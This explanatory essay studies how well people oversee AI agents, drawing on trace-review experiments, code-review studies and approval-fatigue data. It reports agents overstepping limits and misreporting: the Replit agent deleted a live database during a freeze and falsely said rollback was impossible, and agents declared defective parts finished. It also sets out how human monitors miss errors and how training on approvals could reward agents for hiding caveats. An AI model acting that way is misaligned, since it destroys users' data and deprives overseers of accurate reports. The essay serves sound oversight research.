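A false statement about failure can do as much harm as a false claim of success. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025). Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives.

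The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. In a post quoted in an AI Incident Database report, Lemkin later wrote that the rollback did work. If he had accepted the agent's answer, he might have given up on recoverable data.

In a case like this, a log could show whether the agent had attempted a rollback before ruling it out. If it hadn't, the reader would know that its claim was unsupported, but not whether it was true. The product's description might not have settled the question either. According to the version quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, a rollback includes database changes, but it affects the "development environment". Lemkin had lost live data, so the way to find out whether a rollback would work was to try one.

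Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced fixes that included separating development databases from live ones and improving rollback, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Separating the databases limits what an agent can delete even if the agent's statements are unreliable.

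### When to check the end state

An end-state check inspects the files, database or web page after a run instead of relying on the agent's report. For the $686 refund, a program could confirm that the reservation changed as requested, that a refund of the right amount was issued to the right card, and that no other reservation changed. It should query the database directly if possible, because a fault in the agent's tool may have caused the error. It may also need to wait, since an accepted refund can still fail later.

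An end-state check is worth the effort when an agent changes something outside the log and a mistake would be expensive or hard to reverse. Advani recommends such direct checks for high-stakes uses. An end-state check doesn't help verify an agent's claim to have read a contract, because reading usually leaves the contract unchanged, so a reviewer has to rely on the log.

Running the check before the agent writes its final report also helps. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) asked four models to write code for mechanical parts, such as washers and brackets, from written specifications. When the models had one attempt and no measurements, they declared the part finished in 153 of 156 attempts. In 22 of the 156, the part was a valid solid that looked plausible but failed at least one requirement.

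In another version, the harness measured each part and returned its dimensions to the model, but not the targets or a verdict. It accepted a claim of completion only after the model had seen measurements of its final design. The number of valid-looking but wrong parts that the agent declared finished fell from 22 to 5 out of 156. It was 14 when models received the same kind of measurements but could declare a part finished before seeing those for the final design. The order of measuring and claiming therefore seems to matter, although chance could explain the difference between 14 and 5.

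Measurements do not help if the agent fails to act on them. In one of the five remaining cases, a bushing needed a hole 30 mm deep, but the harness reported a depth of 15 mm. The agent noted in its final reply that the hole was half the required depth, yet still declared the part finished. Anyone who read the log, or just the whole reply, would have caught the error.

An end-state check can also miss defects. Rodrigues and colleagues found that their original tests checked the diameter of a hole but not always its depth, so a plate 8 mm thick passed with holes only 5 mm deep. After they tightened the tests and regraded 519 stored attempts, the number of wrong parts that agents had declared finished rose from 31 to 48, because the original tests had missed 17 silent defects.

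### When the task has two readings

One specification in the same study was for an L-shaped bracket with a 60 × 40 mm base and an upright wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands on the base and 48 mm deep if the wall goes behind it. The automatic check required 40 mm. A mechanical engineer on the team, who had not written the specifications or the checks and did not see the automatic verdicts, read the specification as putting the wall behind the base.

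This task accounted for 13 of the 31 wrong parts that agents declared finished across the study's three main setups, and the engineer accepted 9 of those 13. Excluding the task lowers the count from 22 of 156 to 16 of 144 for models with no measurements, and from 5 of 156 to 2 of 144 for models that had to measure first. Measuring first still looks better, but the overall error rates depend partly on whether this task's brackets should count as wrong.

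More detailed logging would not settle that question. The log could record the 48 mm depth accurately, and the end-state check could still correctly reject it under a different reading of the order. Only the person who ordered the bracket can say which depth they wanted. An agent could help by stating its choice in the final report, for example "overall depth 48 mm, with the wall behind the base", so that the customer can object before anyone makes the part. This works only if the agent notices that it made a choice.

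## How well people find errors by reading an agent's trace

Some confident errors leave evidence in the log, but it helps only if a reader finds it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find such evidence, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents. In the third study, participants missed nearly half of the wrong results, even with a display designed to expose them.

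### Supervising an agent with its full trace

The first study used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its trace shows the plan, a description of each action, a summary of each group of actions and regular screenshots. Users can also watch the agent's browser as it works, take over, or change the plan. Participants ran three tasks at once, so they could not watch all of them closely.

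| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong final results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. The scoring was generous, since only one of the ten tuna lists was fully correct but the researchers accepted four others as reasonable. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing but decided the list was good enough. For most of the wrong lists, the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetiser recipes, although the heading for that section was visible.

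These figures show that having the full trace was not enough to get the tasks right. They don't measure how often people detect errors, because a participant who noticed a mistake but couldn't get the agent to fix it still ended up with a wrong result.

Many participants used the trace sparingly. Four focused on the final result, and another four checked further only when something in the output looked wrong. Some had doubts but did not act on them. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

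### The missing youth price

The aquarium task asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes instead of day tickets for four visits. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, a youth ticket costs $30, the toddler gets in free and the passes cost $250. (These prices are invented.) The family would save

4 × (40 + 40 + 30) − 250 = $190

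If the agent can't find the youth price and guesses $20, it gets $150. The arithmetic is correct and all the other prices are real, so someone who checks only the calculation will find nothing wrong.

The agent estimated the youth price in six attempts. Three participants noticed, and none of them went on to find the correct answer.

The agent had also made other choices that affected the total. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, such as an average, the maximum or weekend prices only. If weekend tickets cost $5 more in the example, four weekend visits would raise the savings by $60.

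The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them.

The guessed price and the residency assumption are hard to spot for different reasons. A reader will catch the guess only if they notice that no page supplied the number. The trace looks normal when the agent ignores the box for residents on the aquarium's website, so a reader can catch the assumption only if they know that the box exists and that the agent left it empty.

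### Three shorter displays

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the trace was long, repetitive or hard to follow, so the second study tested three ways of summarising it. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, reviewed finished tasks and either judged whether the agent's answer was correct or said they had too little information to tell.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows, with a frame around repeated work such as looking up reviews for six hikes.

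The **citation** display was a short written justification of the answer. Clicking on an underlined phrase opened the screenshots that supported it.

The **specification** display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, rather than showing events in order. For a Friday train ticket, for example, one requirement would be that the agent searched only for Friday trains. The display marked the requirements the agent had met and listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership did not want guest passes.

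The researchers made these displays by hand to try out the designs before building any software. The full trace was always available next to the summary.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Time on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Time on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 s | 92% | 320 s |
| Citation | 52% | 294 s | 83% | 574 s |
| Specification | 65% | 542 s | 100% | 492 s |

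People judged wrong answers most accurately with the specification display, but they also took the longest with it. The three percentages for wrong answers match 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the specification display led the flowchart by six judgements.

The percentages also don't isolate the effect of the design, because each display had its own set of tasks and some errors may have been easier to suspect than others. One wrong answer in the specification set was that no gym within 200 metres of a New York park offered classes before 7 a.m., which a reader might doubt without help from the display. The flowchart set included a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, an error few people would recognise at a glance.

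The scoring also gave credit for responding "insufficient information" to either wrong answer in the citation set and to one of the two wrong answers in each of the other sets. All three percentages may therefore include people who were unsure but had not found the error.

Reviews took about six and a half minutes on average with the flowchart and citations, and almost nine with the specification. Before each review, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand, and their average estimates ranged from 7.1 to 7.7 minutes. Checking the agent's work therefore took about as long as they expected the task itself to take. The comparison is rough, because the review times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation, and the scale for the estimates stopped at "10+".

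### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Six of the 12 participants gave this reason at least once. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

A summary can describe a badly executed step in the same words as a well executed one. One task in the study was to find the worst-rated series with Ted Danson that had more than one season and was available on Amazon Prime Video. A sensible process would list his series, remove those with a single season, remove those not on Amazon and compare the ratings. The agent answered *Mr. Mayor*, but the correct answer was *CSI: Cyber*. An agent could go through all four steps and still get this wrong if it left *CSI: Cyber* off the first list. A flowchart of that run would look the same as one of a successful run, so a reader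 would have to check the list to catch the mistake.

A flowchart is better at revealing a missing step. In a task about hikes recommended by people with children, one participant noticed that the agent had never read individual reviews to check whether the reviewer had a child. Participants also compared the agent's process with the one they would have used. This is a good way to catch a strange plan, but an agent can still carry out an excellent plan badly.

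Visible evidence could also falsely reassure participants. Some accepted a wrong answer because the display seemed to support every criterion. Several hadn't opened all the screenshots behind a piece of evidence.

The specification display counteracts some of this by directing attention to the result, and one participant liked that it showed what the agent had failed to find. But the researchers ticked requirements even when the trace wrongly recorded them as met. Some participants also found the display hard to follow because it didn't show the order of events. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations.

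### Faster reviews with no more errors caught

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant passage and screenshot, with the important parts highlighted. Twelve new participants used this display for four tasks and the ordinary trace for another four. Half the results in each set were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task, could use a web browser, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The agent ran on GPT-5.

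| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per task | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the person caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when the person caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 (−0.41 to 1.23) |
| Confidence when the person missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

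Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how much individual results vary. It includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference. When participants caught an error, they took 41 seconds less with the new display, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds:

g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 × 0.97 = −0.65

The final factor, 0.97, is the correction. The researchers treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. By that standard, the time saving is medium and the rise in confidence on missed errors is large.

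The interval for the time saving includes zero, so the new display might not make people faster, and the interval for confidence on missed errors only just excludes zero. The calculation for both intervals also treats every judgement as independent, although some came from the same person, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

On these tasks, the new display did not help participants catch more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher with the new display, at 37 correct judgements out of 48 compared with 35, because they rejected two correct results with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

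With the new display, participants were also more confident on average when they missed an error than when they caught one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks next to completed requirements contributed to this, though they did not test a version without them.

Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify. For example, nine of the 12 checked calculations, and some missed an error elsewhere in the same task. Several also ran the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

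### Live pages instead of screenshots

Another way to shorten a trace is to remove steps irrelevant to the answer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 recorded runs of web agents and found that only about 3 of the 12 steps in an average run contained anything needed to check the result. The rest were mostly navigation, dead ends and failed attempts.

Their software, also called HANSEL, picks out the pages the agent relied on, opens them with the agent's search terms and filters still in place, and highlights the relevant parts. In one task, the agent was supposed to find an apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. A reader can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there. An ordinary link might open the site without the agent's search, so the reader wouldn't see the mistake.

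Fourteen people recruited through a university each checked eight answers, four of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for half the tasks and an ordinary chat interface with source links for the other half. Both interfaces included the step-by-step trace. Participants had to submit the right answer themselves, which is harder than rejecting a wrong one.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
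| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Right answer submitted when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Mean time, correct submissions only | 168 s | 130 s |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The improvements in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. The seven-percentage-point gap when the agent was wrong amounts to two answers out of 28.

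HANSEL is working software, unlike the handmade displays in the Microsoft studies, so it makes mistakes of its own. In a separate test, it found 86% of the pages that human readers had marked as evidence. A user who reads only the pages HANSEL selects will sometimes miss one that matters.

### A display that improved accuracy

In one larger experiment, a better display did help people find more errors. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 participants to check a model's solutions to school maths problems. Each person saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. People who read plain text found 73.5% of the errors, while those who saw a diagram with lines connecting each value to the next found 85.6%. The two other interactive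 formats fell in between. People using the diagram were also slightly faster, taking 58 seconds per problem compared with 65 for plain text.

The maths diagram did best here, but the flowchart did worst in the Microsoft study. One likely reason is that the maths diagram kept every value and operation, while the flowchart left out much of the detail of the agent's actions.

The maths problems were also self-contained. One was to find the area of a bathroom in square feet, given the number of six-inch tiles along each side. If a solution converts 60 inches to 6 feet, the reader can find the mistake without looking anything up. Finding an error in an agent's trace often requires information that the trace doesn't contain, such as the resident price in the aquarium example, and a clearer layout of the recorded steps would not supply it.

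The mix of right and wrong solutions was also unusual, because the researchers drew them from a set of 500, of which 450 contained a deliberate error. If participants saw roughly that proportion, they would soon have learned to expect a mistake.

### Oversight while the agent is working

The wrong results in the first Microsoft study came from people who could also intervene during the run. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focused on that kind of supervision, comparing four strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent, and in how closely the person stayed involved.

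The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions participants encountered more reliably than it affected how well they corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they did not improve participants' success at stopping or correcting visible ones as much.

Interviews and comments suggested that participants needed to recognise when their judgement was needed, as well as having the controls. In the aquarium task, that moment was easy to miss because leaving a residency box empty looks like any other step. This is a reason for an agent to ask the user at that point, as Magentic-UI did with one participant, though users would soon tire of an agent that asked about every assumption.

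No strategy was best on every subjective measure. The study tested supervision during the run, so it doesn't show how well people would have found the same problems by reading a trace afterwards.

### How much these studies can support

In the Microsoft and HANSEL studies, a better display seemed to speed up review and raise confidence without clearly improving accuracy. The similar results are some evidence that the pattern isn't specific to one interface, but neither study is large enough to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy.

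In the third Microsoft study, participants caught 54% of the wrong results with both displays. With only 24 judgements of wrong results per display, the margin of error on the difference is about 28 percentage points in either direction. A display that really raised the rate from 54% to 75% could easily have shown no benefit. To detect an increase from 55% to 65% reliably, a study would need about 370 such judgements per display, or roughly 185 people at two each. (These are approximate figures that treat every judgement as independent.)

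It is also unclear how the detection rates would carry over to ordinary use. Participants knew they were looking for errors, and about half or more of the results they saw were wrong. Someone reviewing an agent that is usually right has less reason to be suspicious. Participants also had several minutes per task, and some admitted they would put in less effort in everyday life. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Reviewing the work afterwards was only one of four kinds of oversight, alongside setting controls in advance, planning with the agent and watching it work. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the same interviews show developers using spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

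Even if the laboratory rates did apply, reviewers would miss many errors. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers perform as well as they did with the ordinary trace. They would catch 54 of the wrong results and accept the other 46. They would also reject about 75 of the 900 correct results, although that estimate is based on only two false alarms. About 5% of the accepted results would be wrong, compared with 10% before review.

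The tasks in these studies were short and mostly involved looking up a single correct answer. The average run in the HANSEL analysis had 12 steps, while an agent can now work for hundreds. Longer traces are presumably harder to read, though none of these studies tested this. The studies also don't cover program code, but *Looks Fine to Me (2026)* tests people on silent defects in code.

The agents are also out of date. The second Microsoft study used GPT-4o, the third used GPT-5, and the HANSEL runs came from o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes such as failing to scroll down a page, which could leave reviewers with fewer errors to catch or with errors that are harder to see. The exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current agents, but the reasons people missed errors depend less on the model. For example, a reader can still check the sum and overlook a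 price that the agent guessed.

### Finding a fault once someone suspects one

None of these experiments shows that traces are useless. In the controlled comparisons of agent displays, everyone had the full trace, so the results compare ways of presenting a trace and can't show how much worse people would do without one.

A trace probably helps once someone suspects a problem. In the aquarium example, suppose the family arrives and finds that a youth ticket costs $30. They now know that the agent used the wrong price, and they can search the trace for "20" to find where that number came from, which is much easier than reading the whole trace in case something is wrong.

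One participant in the first Microsoft study described starting with the summary and going into the details after seeing signs of inaccuracy. In the HANSEL study, people using the ordinary interface often switched between the trace and a browser, repeating the agent's actions to see whether they got the same result. One repeated the agent's sorting and filtering steps one by one. In the second Microsoft study, eight participants ranked the displays by how well they would help with checking. The full trace came first on average, although it had come last in all 12 participants' combined ranking by overall preference.

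This evidence is weaker than what an experiment would provide. People who like a trace may not find more errors with it, and those who repeated the agent's actions might have done just as well by starting from scratch. In 10 of the 42 ordinary-interface trials that ended with a correct answer, participants went straight to the browser. In a direct test, researchers would tell two groups that a result is wrong, give only one of them the trace, and measure how long each takes to find the cause.

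Something also has to make the reader suspicious, such as a customer's complaint, a failed end-state check or an odd-looking number. Experience with agents may also help. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about different kinds of agent failure. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only considered it plausible. They also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. The survey collected opinions and didn't measure what people catch. People also know they have experienced a failure only if they noticed it at some point, so the first result could arise even if experience teaches them nothing.

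## Why reviewers stay confident when they miss errors

People also miss many errors when they review code that an agent wrote. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or ask the agent about it. They reviewed the delivered code, not a log of how the agent had written it, so the results apply to logs only indirectly.

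The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it failed visibly, since the automatic checks rejected it and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which means it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants could hand over their work only after it passed, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

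One silent-defect task had no usable outcome, which leaves 71 cases. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%).

### A fault that most tests miss

In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations. A simplified version would be:

```
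total = 0
for charge in charges:
    if charge.status == "approved":
        total = total + charge.amount
    # anything else is ignored, including refunds
```

Here is what three possible tests would show, with invented amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved, $30 approved | $80 | $80 |
| $50 approved, $30 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

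The first test is generic and would pass with or without the fault. The second is more carefully chosen, but it tries the wrong special case from the requirements. Only the third exposes the fault. Asking the agent to "check the code" without mentioning refunds might not expose it either.

Even the third test works only if the reviewer knows the answer should be zero. Someone who runs it and sees $50 might think it looks right, since the member did have a $50 charge.

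### Where the 71 reviews stopped

The researchers traced how far each review got:

| Furthest point reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did extra checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but not the one at fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault after a relevant check | 26 |
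| Fixed the fault by another route | 2 |

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 cases, so a lack of checking explains few of the misses. They made a check relevant to the task's requirements in 40 cases, produced evidence that revealed the fault in 35, and recognised the fault in 30. They fixed it in 26 of those 30. They also fixed the fault in two other cases without a targeted test, at least once by reading and editing the code.

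Most of the 43 failures happened early. In 29, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. When the test cases and required checks both passed, one participant "assumed the solution was correct." Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. By contrast, a participant on a different task noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

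The distinction between generic and relevant checks is somewhat subjective. One researcher labeled all the participants' messages and test code, and a second agreed with 75% of the labels in a sample. The count of 28 fixes doesn't depend on those labels.

### High confidence on easy and hard tasks

The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task. Their average confidence hardly moved:

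| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a person's first-listed request, not their earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
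| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

In the hardest task, the code merged a class from 9:00 to 10:00 with another from 10:00 to 11:00, though the two should stay separate. To find this error, a reviewer has to test a class that starts exactly when another ends.

When participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%). They were slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, by 0.18 points in the first round of tasks and 0.28 points in the second. This difference is too small for a manager to tell from a reviewer's confidence whether the reviewer has missed a defect.

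One likely reason is that passing a generic test feels like evidence that the code is correct. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the code ignores refunds. The first test in the refund example passes either way, so the chance should still be 30% afterwards. But each test the reviewer sees pass may make the code seem safer.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. These ratings averaged 4.14 for the defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, participants gave these ratings after finishing, and finding a fault probably makes people feel thorough. The ratings were also informative only when compared with the same person's usual answers. People who generally rated themselves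 highly did not check more than others.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. They spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured attention by keyboard activity could therefore give higher scores to the tasks where they missed the defect. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably predicted whether someone would find the defect.

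More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects, but even the advanced group missed more than two-fifths. The six beginners fixed about 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced programmers 57%. The skill levels are self-reported, and the beginner and advanced groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the share fixed.

### What changed after feedback

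Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%).

Participants did extra checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds. The checks and participants' interpretation of them seem to have improved in the second round, but participants' confidence barely changed. When the checks produced evidence of the fault, participants recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

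Some participants may have learned more about the study than about reviewing. One said that failing a task made them suspect a trap in the questions. Reviewers at work seldom get feedback like this, because a silent defect can go unnoticed for months.

A visible failure might also make people more careful for a while. In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said that an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%).

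The researchers call this result suggestive, and it may be weaker than it looks. The 9% figure comes from only six participants, and one more success would have doubled it. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the visible failure had only made people briefly more alert, we would expect the rate to fall back to about 39%, not to 9%. Perhaps a single success made them much less careful than at the start, but chance seems at least as likely.

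### Automation complacency

People tend to watch a machine less closely once it has worked well for a while. Researchers call this automation complacency, and they described it long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where automatic controls ran the process and a human operator stood by to take over.

Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A classic remedy was to make operators write a log by hand, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

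The other problem was that operators can't notice a fault unless they know how the process should behave, and people lose this knowledge when they don't use it. A plant that rarely needs human help may therefore need to spend the most on training its operators.

The coding results look more like the knowledge problem. Participants spent only minutes on each task and nearly always did some extra checking, but they mostly failed to work out which test would reveal the fault. Being more alert might help a little, but a reviewer who doesn't think to test refunds will still miss the refund error.

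Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". This fits the earlier experiment on failed tool calls, where the model invented answers only when the tool returned "ok" instead of an error. The advice is hard to follow when a defect is silent, because the software would first have to detect that something was wrong.

### How developers check agents' work

The developers whom Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed relied on similar signals. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. They also skimmed summaries, file changes and the agent's stated reasons for anything odd. Most of them seldom watched the agent work, but they usually gave it small tasks, which made this less risky.

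Several developers pointed out that test results are only as reliable as the tests. This matters especially when the agent writes both the code and the tests. An agent that overlooked refunds when it wrote the billing code may well overlook them again when it writes the tests.

Some developers trusted the agent most on work they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing the outputs helps catch one agent's random mistakes, but it is less useful if both agents misread the request in the same way.

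Not everyone worked like this. One developer approved every line because colleagues needed to rely on that developer's knowledge of the code. Several developers gave agents much more freedom on prototypes than on production software.

Full review also takes a lot of effort. Developers found the agent's code slower to read than their own, and after each correction they felt they had to reread all of it in case the agent had changed something else. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to this workload, not as laziness. Their evidence comes from 17 interviews in mid-2025, 12 of them with people at a single company, so it can't establish how common these habits are.

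The agent's final report is a poor guide to which sessions need a closer look. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, a model that saw only this report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. Reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the session later needed human correction.

### Approving almost everything

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. People can then stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

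According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything out of habit.

Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers to see how people respond to a dangerous request. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

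Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where none of their own projects were at risk. The people who saw the command late may also have differed from those who saw it early, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. But even if developers at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

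This looks like Bainbridge's attention problem, because the dangerous command was on the screen and the tester only had to read it. The refund fault, by contrast, was hard to find.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

### The case against current agent design

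Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent design makes this kind of failure likely and then makes it worse. (Passi also co-wrote the interview study.)

An agent's user has to approve actions, judge results and keep track of a long plan while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces information faster than anyone can read it and organises it around its own processing rather than around the decisions the user has to make. The EU AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of over-reliance, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep this up at every decision.

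They also argue that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires. Someone who no longer writes code gets less practice at noticing what is wrong with it. They cite studies that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking and lost skills, although much of that evidence comes from other kinds of AI or automation. The finding that better programmers caught more silent defects fits the argument, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's skills had declined.

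Finally, training may make the problem worse, because developers can use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. Suppose an agent can end the billing task by reporting either "Done, all checks pass" or the same message plus "I have not tested refunds." If tired users approve the first report 95% of the time and the second 80%, training on approvals will favour the first. Later users then get less warning and approve even more readily. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a real product.

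They propose many remedies. A reviewer could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or review related changes together instead of approving them one at a time. Employers could schedule breaks and regular practice without AI, and stop rewarding people for how much work they approve. Employers could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors might not cause this loss of trust if the employer tells reviewers about them soon afterwards. Results improved in the second round of the coding experiment, which suggests that such feedback can work, but the improvement might not last. Mitchell and colleagues don't test their remedies, and they acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace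 surveillance.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these are necessary but not sufficient, because a tired reviewer has to read them too. The trace-display studies give this reply some support, since better displays raised reviewers' confidence without clearly improving their accuracy.

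### When less checking makes sense

A different reply is that people are right not to check everything. Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work contains an error, *d* the chance that a check finds it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

p · d · L > c

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 2% of its tasks, and a check takes five minutes of a developer's time, worth $5. In the coding experiment, participants who made a relevant check then fixed the fault in 26 of 40 cases, so take *d* as 65%. The check pays for itself if an error would cost more than about $385. For a prototype where an error costs $50, the expected benefit is 65 cents, so the developer should skip the check. For a billing system where an error costs $5,000, the expected benefit is $65.

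In the interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, users described checking important work and letting low-stakes work through. Users may also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That strategy is sensible for visible failures, but users have no reason to step in when a defect is silent.

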